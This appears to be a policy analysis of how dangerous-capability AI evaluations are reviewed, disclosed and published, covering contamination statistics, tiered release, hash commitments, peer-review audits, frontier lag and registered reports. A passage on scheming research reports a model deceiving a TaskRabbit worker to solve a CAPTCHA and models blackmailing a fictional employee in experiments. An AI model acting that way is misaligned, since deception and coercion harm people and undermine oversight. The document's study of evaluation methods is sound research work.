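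standard error of the gap = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions. The result is √(0.0008 + 0.0046), or about 7.4 points, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so it is reasonable to suspect contamination. With only 25 private questions, the same gap would be 1.6 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

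| Public questions | Private questions | Standard error of a 16-point gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 10.0 points | 1.6 |
| 200 | 50 | 7.4 points | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 6.8 points | 2.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 5.6 points | 2.9 |
| 125 | 125 | 5.6 points | 2.9 |

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller, private set. Writing another 1,800 public questions would barely reduce it, while moving 75 of the original 250 from the public set to the private one would reduce it a lot without requiring any new questions. But half of the test would then be private, which might break the NeurIPS rule about the main contribution.

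Fifty private questions can catch severe contamination, but they would usually miss a model whose public score was inflated by ten points. They also give only a rough estimate of the model's uncontaminated score, since the 95% confidence interval around 64% runs from roughly 51% to 77%. Both a harmless model and a worrying one could score in that range.

The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. Choosing the private questions at random makes this true on average. If the authors hold back their hardest questions, a gap in scores will appear even without contamination. A useful check is to run a model trained before the test came out. It can't have seen the public questions, so it should do about equally well on both sets if they are equally difficult.

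A small gap doesn't prove a model is uncontaminated. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. That would also raise the model's score on the private questions and shrink the gap. ISED therefore argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially.

Private questions also become less secure with use. Unless the developer hands over the model, a tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers to get answers. Testers can ask the developer not to store the questions, but they usually can't check whether it complies.

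### Showing different things to different people

A held-out set doesn't help when all of a test's questions are hazardous. In that case, ISED suggests basing disclosure on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, could see more under suitable controls. Developers may need the details of any weakness to fix it.

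For a test about dangerous viruses, the public paper could report how many questions there were, which broad topics they covered, and how experts wrote and checked them. A government institute could read the questions themselves, and the developer could see its model's most dangerous answers.

Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels, based on what researchers release and when. It was designed for alignment research, but it works just as well for capability tests. The last column compares it with the NeurIPS data rules:

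| Level | What researchers release | Would it satisfy NeurIPS in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where legal, the evaluation pipeline and overall results | Yes |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details | Yes, if the main contribution is still public |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who repeat or attack the work | Probably not, because too few people qualify |
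| L3, delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is secret, then the material once the risk falls | Only if the release comes before the camera-ready deadline |

Contamination is mostly an L1 problem, so the conference can handle it. Hazardous biology usually needs L2. L3 suits attack methods, but software companies don't schedule their fixes to meet conference deadlines.

Researchers could abuse this system by calling anything embarrassing a hazard. Navaie wants a committee to approve each restriction, with at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert on the subject. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how much harm that could do, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies and when to reconsider. A public log would list the members' names and the basic facts of the decision. Anyone could challenge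 the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new.

The public log is the best part of this proposal, because it takes little effort and lets readers see what is missing. The committee is harder to defend as it stands, because the lead researcher has an obvious interest in the outcome and a doctoral student with one hazardous benchmark would struggle to assemble the other members. Navaie has tested a scoring system for papers, but not the committees.

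### Checking a test without publishing it

A conference could let a few cleared reviewers read the hidden material and vouch for it. Reviewers normally stay anonymous, though, so authors would have to send dangerous questions to people whose identities they couldn't check. The programme chairs know who the reviewers are and could vet them, but they would need help from someone who knows how to screen people for this purpose. Everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' judgement, as they already do for most of what a paper leaves out.

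Reviewers don't need to read every question. If they check the answers to 30 questions chosen at random from a large test and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all the answers are wrong. The questions have to be chosen at random because authors would naturally pick good ones.

Ordinary readers could see synthetic sample items, made-up questions in the same style without the hazardous content. ISED mentions these as a possible supplement to information about how the dataset was made. Readers could use them to judge whether the questions are clear and whether the format gives away the answers, so the samples might well have revealed that WMDP's right answers tend to be the longest. Readers couldn't use them to check that the real answer key is correct.

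Readers may also worry that a team changed its test after seeing the scores, for example by dropping questions that made a client's model look dangerous. Cryptographic commitments can rule this out without revealing the questions. The procedure is simple:

1. Before testing any models, the team puts the questions, answers and scoring rule in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The team publishes the code with a date.
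3. After the results come out, the team gives the original file to an auditor, who runs the same function and compares the codes.

Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. So if the codes match, the test hasn't changed. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents of a short file and confirming the guess. A team can also publish a separate code for each question, which lets it reveal one later without revealing the others.

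This works well with random checks. The team first publishes a code for every question, and then the reviewers draw 30 numbers. The team can't fix a bad question after learning that it was chosen.

A commitment proves only that a test matches its published code. The test could still be terrible, and the team could have run the model carelessly or reported the wrong score. A dishonest team could publish codes for ten versions of a test and later mention only the one that gave the result it wanted, so someone has to keep a list of every code the team registers. Navaie includes both lists of file hashes and spot checks by outsiders among the measures against gaming. Publishing a commitment takes very little effort, so teams that run private evaluations have little excuse not to do it.

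### What happened with bird flu

Biologists have already argued publicly about publishing only part of a study. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, showed that altered forms of H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

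The plan depended on a system for giving those details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and none existed. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough, partly because national laws differed, and they favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its position, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

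People still disagree about whether that was the right decision. Supporters argued that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics thought the risk of misuse or an accident was too high. But the middle option failed for a practical reason, which was that the journals had no approved list of readers who could receive the text cut from a paper.

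Evaluations should be easier to publish in part than the flu papers. The flu teams' methods were a large part of what other scientists wanted from the papers, but a policymaker can use a model's score without reading the questions. Researchers who want to check the score still need access to the questions, and a conference can't arrange that in the few weeks before a camera-ready deadline. It would have to decide who can see hazardous material, and who does the vetting, before it receives the first paper.

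## What does peer review add to an evaluation, and what does it cost in time?

Open-data rules keep some dangerous capability evaluations out of conferences. How much this matters depends on what peer review would have done for them. Reviewers can make authors fix mistakes, and they can protect readers by rejecting bad work. But review takes months, and AI companies release new models in the meantime.

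A good way to measure the benefit of peer review would be to score reviewed and unreviewed evaluations against the same criteria, without telling the scorers which were which. Nobody seems to have done this. Several audits have each covered only one group, so any comparison between the groups is rough.

### Weaknesses in reviewed benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of 46,114 papers, 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract, and a language model was used to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about the construct validity of each benchmark. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

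Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area:

| What the authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

A dangerous result can go unnoticed without a human baseline. OpenAI's o3 answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which would look like a failure if readers didn't know that virologists scored much lower.

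Missing statistics are easier to fix, because a margin of error takes minutes to calculate. For a score near 50% on the test's 322 questions, the 95% margin is about 5.5 percentage points. The rise from 52% for GPT-5.5 to 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, although comparing the two models question by question would give a more precise answer. On OpenAI's test with 21 unpublished biology results, the margin would be about 21 points. Reviewers could have required this calculation, but about five in six of the published papers included nothing like it.

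The percentages in the table are approximate. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately. The audit also covers only papers that passed peer review, which is a bigger limitation. Reviewers may have rejected hundreds of worse benchmarks, in which case the published ones would be flawed but still better than the average submission. Unreviewed work can be good too. Bean and colleagues twice cite Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind as an example of good practice, and that team released its dangerous capability evaluations as a preprint.

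*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general. It combined each model's results on standard tests, such as maths and general knowledge, into one capability score and correlated that score with the model's safety results. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The correlation was 82% for a test of ethical knowledge and 81% for a test of common misconceptions, while ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety.

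WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, also correlated with general capability, at 81% to 88%. But a high WMDP score counts as less safe, so a company can't use it to pass off a more capable model as safer. Ren and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing. Still, if a model's general scores already predict its WMDP score, a tester learns little from running WMDP, unless the developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the model.

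WMDP also shows that reviewers can miss flaws. ICML accepted it even though models could answer many of the biology questions from the answer options alone. Testing for this is simple, but reviewers may not think to do it.

Tests of safeguards are even more sensitive to small choices. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that these tests typically use 100 to 500 harmful prompts, though some use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Small, reasonable differences in set-up also moved one attack's measured success rate between 71% and 85%, so two teams could disagree about a safeguard without either having made a mistake.

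Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to demand results on the full dataset for a paper's main claims. They acknowledge that many academics can't afford the computing time, so a stricter rule might improve quality while reducing the number of evaluations.

### Is unreviewed work worse?

Some of the best-known unreviewed research on AI safety is about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those studies relied heavily on anecdotes. Excitement about them faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed his recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

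Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that scheming research has similar faults, including anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated conclusions. One of their examples is a widely repeated story from the GPT-4 system card, in which the model deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People less often mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

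Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on several of the criticised studies, replied the same month. Hubinger agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls, but argued that a single demonstration can show that a model is capable of a behaviour if it is too sophisticated to be chance. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* also reports that Hubinger defended an experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, saying that the researchers had made its artificial set-up "extremely front-and-centre". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected to being "lumped in" with the studies that deserved the criticism.

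Hubinger's distinction is useful for dangerous capability evaluations. If a model finds and exploits a serious software flaw by itself, one verified success is strong evidence. But someone still has to record how much help the model had, which was the problem with the TaskRabbit story. Uplift studies, by contrast, always need a control group.

Peer review would probably have caught some of the problems in company reports. Almost any reviewer would have asked Reflection AI to add a group without AI to its trial with novices, and asked Anthropic how a model could reach a danger threshold of 125%.

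Such errors have consequences beyond the paper. Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that evaluations steer money and researchers towards particular threats, so an exaggerated result takes resources away from other problems. Mayne, who also worked on the audit of 445 benchmarks, concedes that frightening demonstrations may attract more resources than they misdirect. In the long term, exaggerated results damage the field's credibility and make it harder to tell whether the field is making progress.

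Company reports also vary in how much they disclose. To improve disclosure, the STREAM reporting standard (2025) sets out what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. Readers need those details to judge whether a low score means the model is harmless or the testers made little effort.

Academic papers often leave out the same kind of information. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked 4,757 academic papers that evaluated language models, including both reviewed articles and preprints. Only 18.4% stated when the tests took place. Of the 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was switched on, although this can greatly affect a score.

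Papers in stricter journals may be more likely to report test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers from the top tenth of journals, in which 50.9% gave a test date. In their own sample, 28% of medical papers did. The top journals may have demanded more detail or attracted more careful authors. About half of the papers in those journals still omitted the date, which takes one line to report.

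### Review is not replication

Reviewers mostly judge the written paper and seldom repeat the tests, so a paper can pass peer review without anyone outside the team having checked that its result is correct.

Navaie's pilot, which found no independent verification of the central claim in any of ten alignment papers, is the most direct evidence of this gap. It is weak evidence about evaluations in particular because only three of the ten papers were about red-teaming or safety evaluation. By the same statistical method, the share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28% based on all ten papers and 56% based on those three alone. Even if a fifth of alignment papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would include no such papers about 11% of the time.

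The measure is also biased against new papers, because other researchers usually can't repeat a study until it is public. A better measure would count checks made in the two or three years after publication. Navaie plans a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder, which would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove this bias.

Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, so authors seem willing to admit uncertainty. But readers have little independent evidence of how serious those limitations are.

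Some unreviewed evaluations provide a more independent check on developers than academic papers do. SecureBio's pre-release reports on OpenAI models, for example, are not peer reviewed, but they give readers evidence beyond OpenAI's own tests. This check is still not fully independent, because SecureBio depends on OpenAI for access.

### The 2026 calendar

NeurIPS 2026 had a submission deadline of May 6 and sent out decisions on September 24. The conference begins on December 6. Authors who met the deadline therefore waited 141 days for a decision and will have waited 214 days to present their work. Over the same period, OpenAI released several models:

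| Date in 2026 | NeurIPS | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | | GPT-5.5 becomes available to developers |
| May 6 | Submission deadline | |
| June | Papers under review | GPT-5.6 Sol comes out |
| September 24 | Decisions | |
| October 26 | | SecureBio gets access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 13 | | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | | GPT-6.2 Astra comes out |
| December 6 | Conference begins | |

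A team that submitted a virology paper in May could have tested GPT-5.5, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores about nine points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, not counting questions it refuses. The paper's headline result would therefore be out of date before the conference. The team could add results for newer models to the final version, but reviewers wouldn't have assessed them.

SecureBio took 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, about an eighth of the time NeurIPS took to reach a decision. Some testers who spoke to Axios get only a few days. In that time, a team can run an existing benchmark, but it can't recruit virologists to write new questions or run a proper trial with novices. It also has little time to try different prompts and tools, so a low score from a rushed test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

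Conference review is too slow to influence the release of a particular model, but it may be fast enough for a test that people will reuse. The Virology Capabilities Test came out in April 2025, and SecureBio was still using it 19 months later. If its makers had waited seven months for a conference, the test would have lost some, but not most, of its useful life. A warning about one model is most useful before the model's release, or at least before the next model replaces it.

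### How far behind are published evaluations?

*Frontier Lag* gives the best measurement of how out of date academic evaluations are. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of research papers for work on language models dated January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, and a language model identified 18,574 that met their criteria, mainly that the paper reported a numerical result from testing a named model on a practical task.

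They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score means nothing by itself, but the difference between two scores shows how far apart the models are:

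gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. If a team tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 was the best available, the model it tested would be 7.9 points behind. The average gap between successive major generations of a model is about 12 points.

Among the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score, the median gap between the models in the papers and the best available model was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available model was improving by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers were improving only about two-thirds as fast.

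The formula requires a test date, which most papers don't give. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 points | 6.03 points |
| 90 days | 12.63 points | 5.12 points |
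| 180 days | 10.45 points | 4.07 points |
| 270 days | 7.74 points | 3.07 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points | 1.83 points |

For the 746 scored papers that stated their test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, and at least a quarter had no gap. One explanation for the difference is that most researchers ran their tests more than 180 days before publication. Assuming a 180-day delay would then mean comparing their papers with models that didn't exist when they did the work. A typical delay of about a year between testing and publication would account for nearly all of the difference.

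Another explanation is that the 746 papers are unusual. They make up only 6% of the papers with a score, and authors who record their test dates may be more careful about choosing models. Test dates also appear in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers. Both explanations could be partly right, and the data can't show how much each contributes.

Vague model names also increase the larger figure. When a paper mentioned only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Excluding every paper with such a mention reduces the median gap to 7.49 points. The gap remained positive under every assumption they tried, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

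*Frontier Lag* bears only indirectly on dangerous capabilities. It covers papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, plus a large group of others. Someone testing whether a chatbot can mark essays may have good reasons to use a cheap model, but people testing for dangerous capabilities usually want the strongest one they can get. The median gap was 12.63 points in education but only 3.09 in scientific reasoning, which is probably the closest of the five fields to a biology evaluation.

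Old models would be especially misleading if they were common in papers that concluded AI couldn't do something. Gringras and Salahshoor tested a version of this by comparing papers with negative and positive conclusions, and found no clear difference in the gap. Their sample therefore shows no sign that negative papers used unusually weak models.

### Delay, budgets and access

The formula for the gap compares models on the day of the test, so in principle, time spent on review after that day doesn't add to it. A positive gap means the researchers used a weaker model than the best one available when they did the work.

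Faster peer review wouldn't have changed some researchers' choice to test a weaker model. In about a third of the scored papers, a stronger model from the same family and of about the same age was already available by the estimated test date. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was already out. The stronger model may have cost too much, or the researchers may not have had access to it. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that grants should pay for access to the best models, but they didn't measure how much of the gap money would close.

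Review then adds a delay of its own. If the best available model improves by 12.5 points a year, it gains about 4.8 points in the 141 days between a NeurIPS submission and a decision, and 7.3 points by the start of the conference. The relative importance of delay therefore depends on which estimate of the gap is right:

| Gap on the test date | Added by 141 days of review | Total at decision | Share due to review |
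|---|---|---|---|
| 3.52 points | 4.8 points | 8.3 points | 58% |
| 10.45 points | 4.8 points | 15.3 points | 31% |

This illustration is rough because it applies a conference's timetable to papers that mostly appeared elsewhere and assumes that authors submit on the day they finish testing. The larger gap may include some hidden delay if the true test dates were earlier than assumed. On either estimate, a substantial gap would remain even with instant review or with unlimited money for model access.

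The index can't measure how limited access affects dangerous capability evaluations. An academic who tests the newest model through an ordinary account would have a gap of zero, even though content filters and refusals could hide much of what the model can do.

### Do preprints remove the delay?

Authors can post a preprint on the day they finish, so readers don't have to wait for reviewers. METR did this with its time-horizon study, and Beyer and colleagues posted their critique of safety evaluations in March 2025, more than a year before it appeared at ICML.

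Preprints in *Frontier Lag* look more up to date, with a median gap of 2.91 points for those on the main preprint server, compared with 12.63 for journal articles. The true difference is probably smaller. The calculation seems to assume a 180-day delay between testing and publication for preprints too, but many authors post them much sooner. Those authors may have had better models available than the calculation allows for, so their true gap would be larger. Journal articles often take longer than 180 days, so their true gap would be smaller. The two groups also cover different subjects, and Gringras and Salahshoor say that their design can't isolate the effect of peer review.

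Peer review obliges at least a few people to read a paper, which posting a preprint does not. The scheming studies attracted detailed criticism as preprints because they were famous, and the argument between Hubinger and the UK AI Security Institute took less than a month. An obscure preprint about a chemical hazard might get no criticism, and a policymaker could mistake that for approval.

Preprints also do little for an academic's career. A doctoral student who posted an evaluation in May 2026 and had it rejected in September may have helped its readers, but would have no peer-reviewed publication to show a hiring committee.

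## Would registered reports help?

Conference reviewers see an evaluation only once it is finished, so researchers can lose a year of work to a rejection. With a registered report, reviewers judge the plan first. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. That promise could make a slow, careful evaluation a much safer choice for an academic, but the format has barely been tried in machine learning.

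### Two stages of review

At stage one, authors submit their research question, any preliminary evidence and the methods they intend to use. Reviewers decide whether the question matters and whether the methods could answer it, and they can ask for changes while the plan is still easy to change. If the plan passes, it gets "in-principle acceptance" and the authors do the work. At stage two, reviewers check only that the authors did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) write in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* that journals choose articles by their question, theory and methods. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* was the first to accept registered reports, in 2013. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 295 journals accepted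 them by June 2021, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences.

Plain preregistration is a weaker commitment than a registered report. Before starting a study, researchers post their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis on a website that adds a time stamp. Readers can later see whether the researchers switched to a more flattering outcome or stopped collecting data at a convenient moment. But nobody has to review the plan, and journals can still reject the paper if the result is dull. Preregistration can therefore make a study more believable without making it any better for the researcher's career, which matters most for supply.

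### The evidence from psychology

Registered reports are mainly a response to publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish results that support a hypothesis and leave the rest unpublished. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

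A gap of 52 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from researchers choosing which format to use. Someone who doubts a famous study and wants to repeat it has a good reason to pick a registered report, since a journal might otherwise reject a failed replication. Registered reports may therefore test hypotheses that are less likely to be true, on average. Still, the 96% success rate in standard papers is suspicious by itself. In the reviews that Smaldino and McElreath collected, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, so psychologists could hardly succeed 96% of the time if they published everything, unless most of the effects they study are large.

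The Center for Open Science also describes a study, led by Courtney Soderberg and Tim Errington, that compared the quality of 29 published registered reports with that of 57 other papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each of 353 researchers reviewed one registered report and one comparison paper on 19 criteria, reading the methods before the results. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19. The difference was substantial for overall quality and for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but slight for novelty, where the uncertainty range included a small advantage for the comparison papers.

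Matching on lead author partly rules out the explanation that careful people prefer registered reports, but not the possibility that people save the format for their best-planned projects. Errington likewise notes that without random assignment, the causal claim depends on how good the matches were. Registered reports are cited about as often as other articles in the same journals, so the extra rigour doesn't seem to reduce the attention authors get.

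Five years later, the evidence is still thin. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026) summarises a review of research on registered reports in psychology. The review found limited but promising results and warned that the benefits may depend on how well reviewers do their job. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, may provide better evidence. In it, journals run randomised trials of a related format, in which reviewers approve a plan for the extra work they want on a submitted paper before the authors carry it out.

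Authors also don't always stick to their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 385 preregistrations and registered reports in brain-wave research. Ninety-two had led to published papers, and only 15 of those fully followed the plan. On average, the papers matched about 60% of what their authors had registered. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, doesn't suspect fraud and thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes. He is probably right, but readers can't tell whether an unreported change was harmless or made to get a better result.

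### What machine learning has tried

NeurIPS hosted a trial of the format in 2020, after a smaller one at a computer vision conference. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* explains that authors submitted papers without results, and reviewers judged the argument and experimental design instead of comparing scores. The organisers hoped this would stop researchers from repeating each other's unpublished failures. The 23 completed papers in the proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, cover subjects such as video generation and hand-pose estimation, and none tested for dangerous capabilities.

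Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, called this a success and repeated it in 2021. The second round went worse. The workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, but only three became papers in the proceedings, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The other seven teams may have published elsewhere. But a promise of publication is a weak incentive if the publication carries little prestige, so they may instead have decided that a workshop paper wasn't worth six months of experiments once they already had a talk and a poster.

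Discussion of registered reports in natural language processing has been mostly theoretical. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, and knew of no journal in the field that offered registered reports. They wanted journals to offer them, partly because researchers with an accepted plan can take the time the work needs without worrying that someone else will publish first. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) added that early feedback is worth more as computing gets more expensive.

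Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One, a sceptic, worries that preregistration would push students towards safe, predictable hypotheses and give reviewers more work. The sceptic also points out that most language researchers use existing datasets, so they can explore the data first and "predict" the answer afterwards. This last problem is much smaller for a new dangerous capability evaluation, because its makers write fresh questions and nobody can see a model's answers before the test exists.

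Two later proposals are more useful as designs. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits preregistration into two steps. Researchers register the problem and the measure of success before training a model, and register again before running it on the final test data. Hofman and colleagues tried this with practising machine learning researchers, and concluded that several of them might have overestimated their model's performance without it. They also give an example of why the measure of success matters. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts do. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both might be tempted to publish only the first result.

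*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) considers experiments that treat models like human subjects. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could therefore pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro provides a template for authors to register the exact model version and the full text of each prompt, and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

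Vaccaro argues that preregistration is needed more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since nothing else stops people from trying settings until one gives the result they want. This is a reply to some economists who have argued that preregistration is pointless for such experiments. Vaccaro's argument seems right, and it applies whether people want a model to look safe or alarming.

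### A preregistered uplift study

Uplift studies are the dangerous capability evaluations most like psychology experiments. They have human participants, a control group and usually one main hypothesis, and they cost too much to repeat until they give the desired result. At least one large uplift study has been preregistered. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, which ran at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

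The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The staff told them the goals but not the methods. The people who assessed the samples and analysed the data didn't know which group each participant was in. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and a detailed statistical plan while it was running, before anyone unmasked the groups.

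The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

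The main result is null, but it is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, they would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as they had, to raise that chance to 80%.

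Preregistration also didn't stop Hong and colleagues from changing their trial. On the second day, they relaxed the rule for moving on from the first task because too many people were failing it. After the trial, but before unmasking the groups, they cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original value. Participants also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out, the latter only four days before the end. All of these changes look reasonable, and readers can judge them because the paper reports what changed and when. Such disclosure is much better than the usual practice in the brain-wave studies.

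If the trial had been a registered report, stage-one reviewers might have questioned the expected success rates and asked for a larger pilot study, which Hong and colleagues now suggest for future trials. But experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it, so reviewers could easily have done the same. A registered report's guarantee of publication would have mattered more to an academic. Hong and colleagues could post a null result online because their careers didn't obviously depend on publishing it in a journal, but a doctoral student who spent a summer on the same trial would have taken a much bigger career risk.

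Other uplift research shows why null results need to be public. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Participants did those tasks on a computer, where a model can do much of the work itself. The two results don't contradict each other, but a policymaker who heard only about the more exciting one would badly misjudge what AI does for a novice at a laboratory bench.

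### The hours again

In the earlier made-up example, a careful evaluation takes 1,000 hours and a conference accepts 25% of submissions, so a researcher who drops whatever is rejected spends 4,000 hours per accepted paper. Now suppose that writing the plan takes 200 of the 1,000 hours, and that a journal accepts 25% of plans:

hours per accepted paper = hours on the plan ÷ chance of acceptance + hours on the rest

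That comes to 200 ÷ 0.25 + 800, or 1,600 hours. The quick benchmark still takes 1,000 hours, so the careful evaluation now needs 1.6 times as much credit to be worthwhile, instead of four times. A shorter plan would narrow the gap further but can't close it, because the researcher still has to write three unsuccessful plans.

The format's effect on risk is more impressive. With 4,000 hours, a researcher could make four careful evaluations in the ordinary way and have a 32% chance that none is accepted. They could instead write up to 16 plans and have 800 hours left to carry one out. The chance that journals reject all 16 is 1%, the same as for 16 quick papers. For a doctoral student, the lower risk is probably a better argument for the format than its effect on the average.

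Researchers who persist after a rejection gain less:

| What the researcher does after a rejection | Quick benchmark | Careful evaluation, ordinary review | Careful evaluation, registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the project | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Resubmits until accepted, at 40 hours per revision | 370 hours | 1,120 hours | 1,120 hours |
| The same, but revising a finished evaluation takes 160 hours | 370 hours | 1,480 hours | 1,120 hours |

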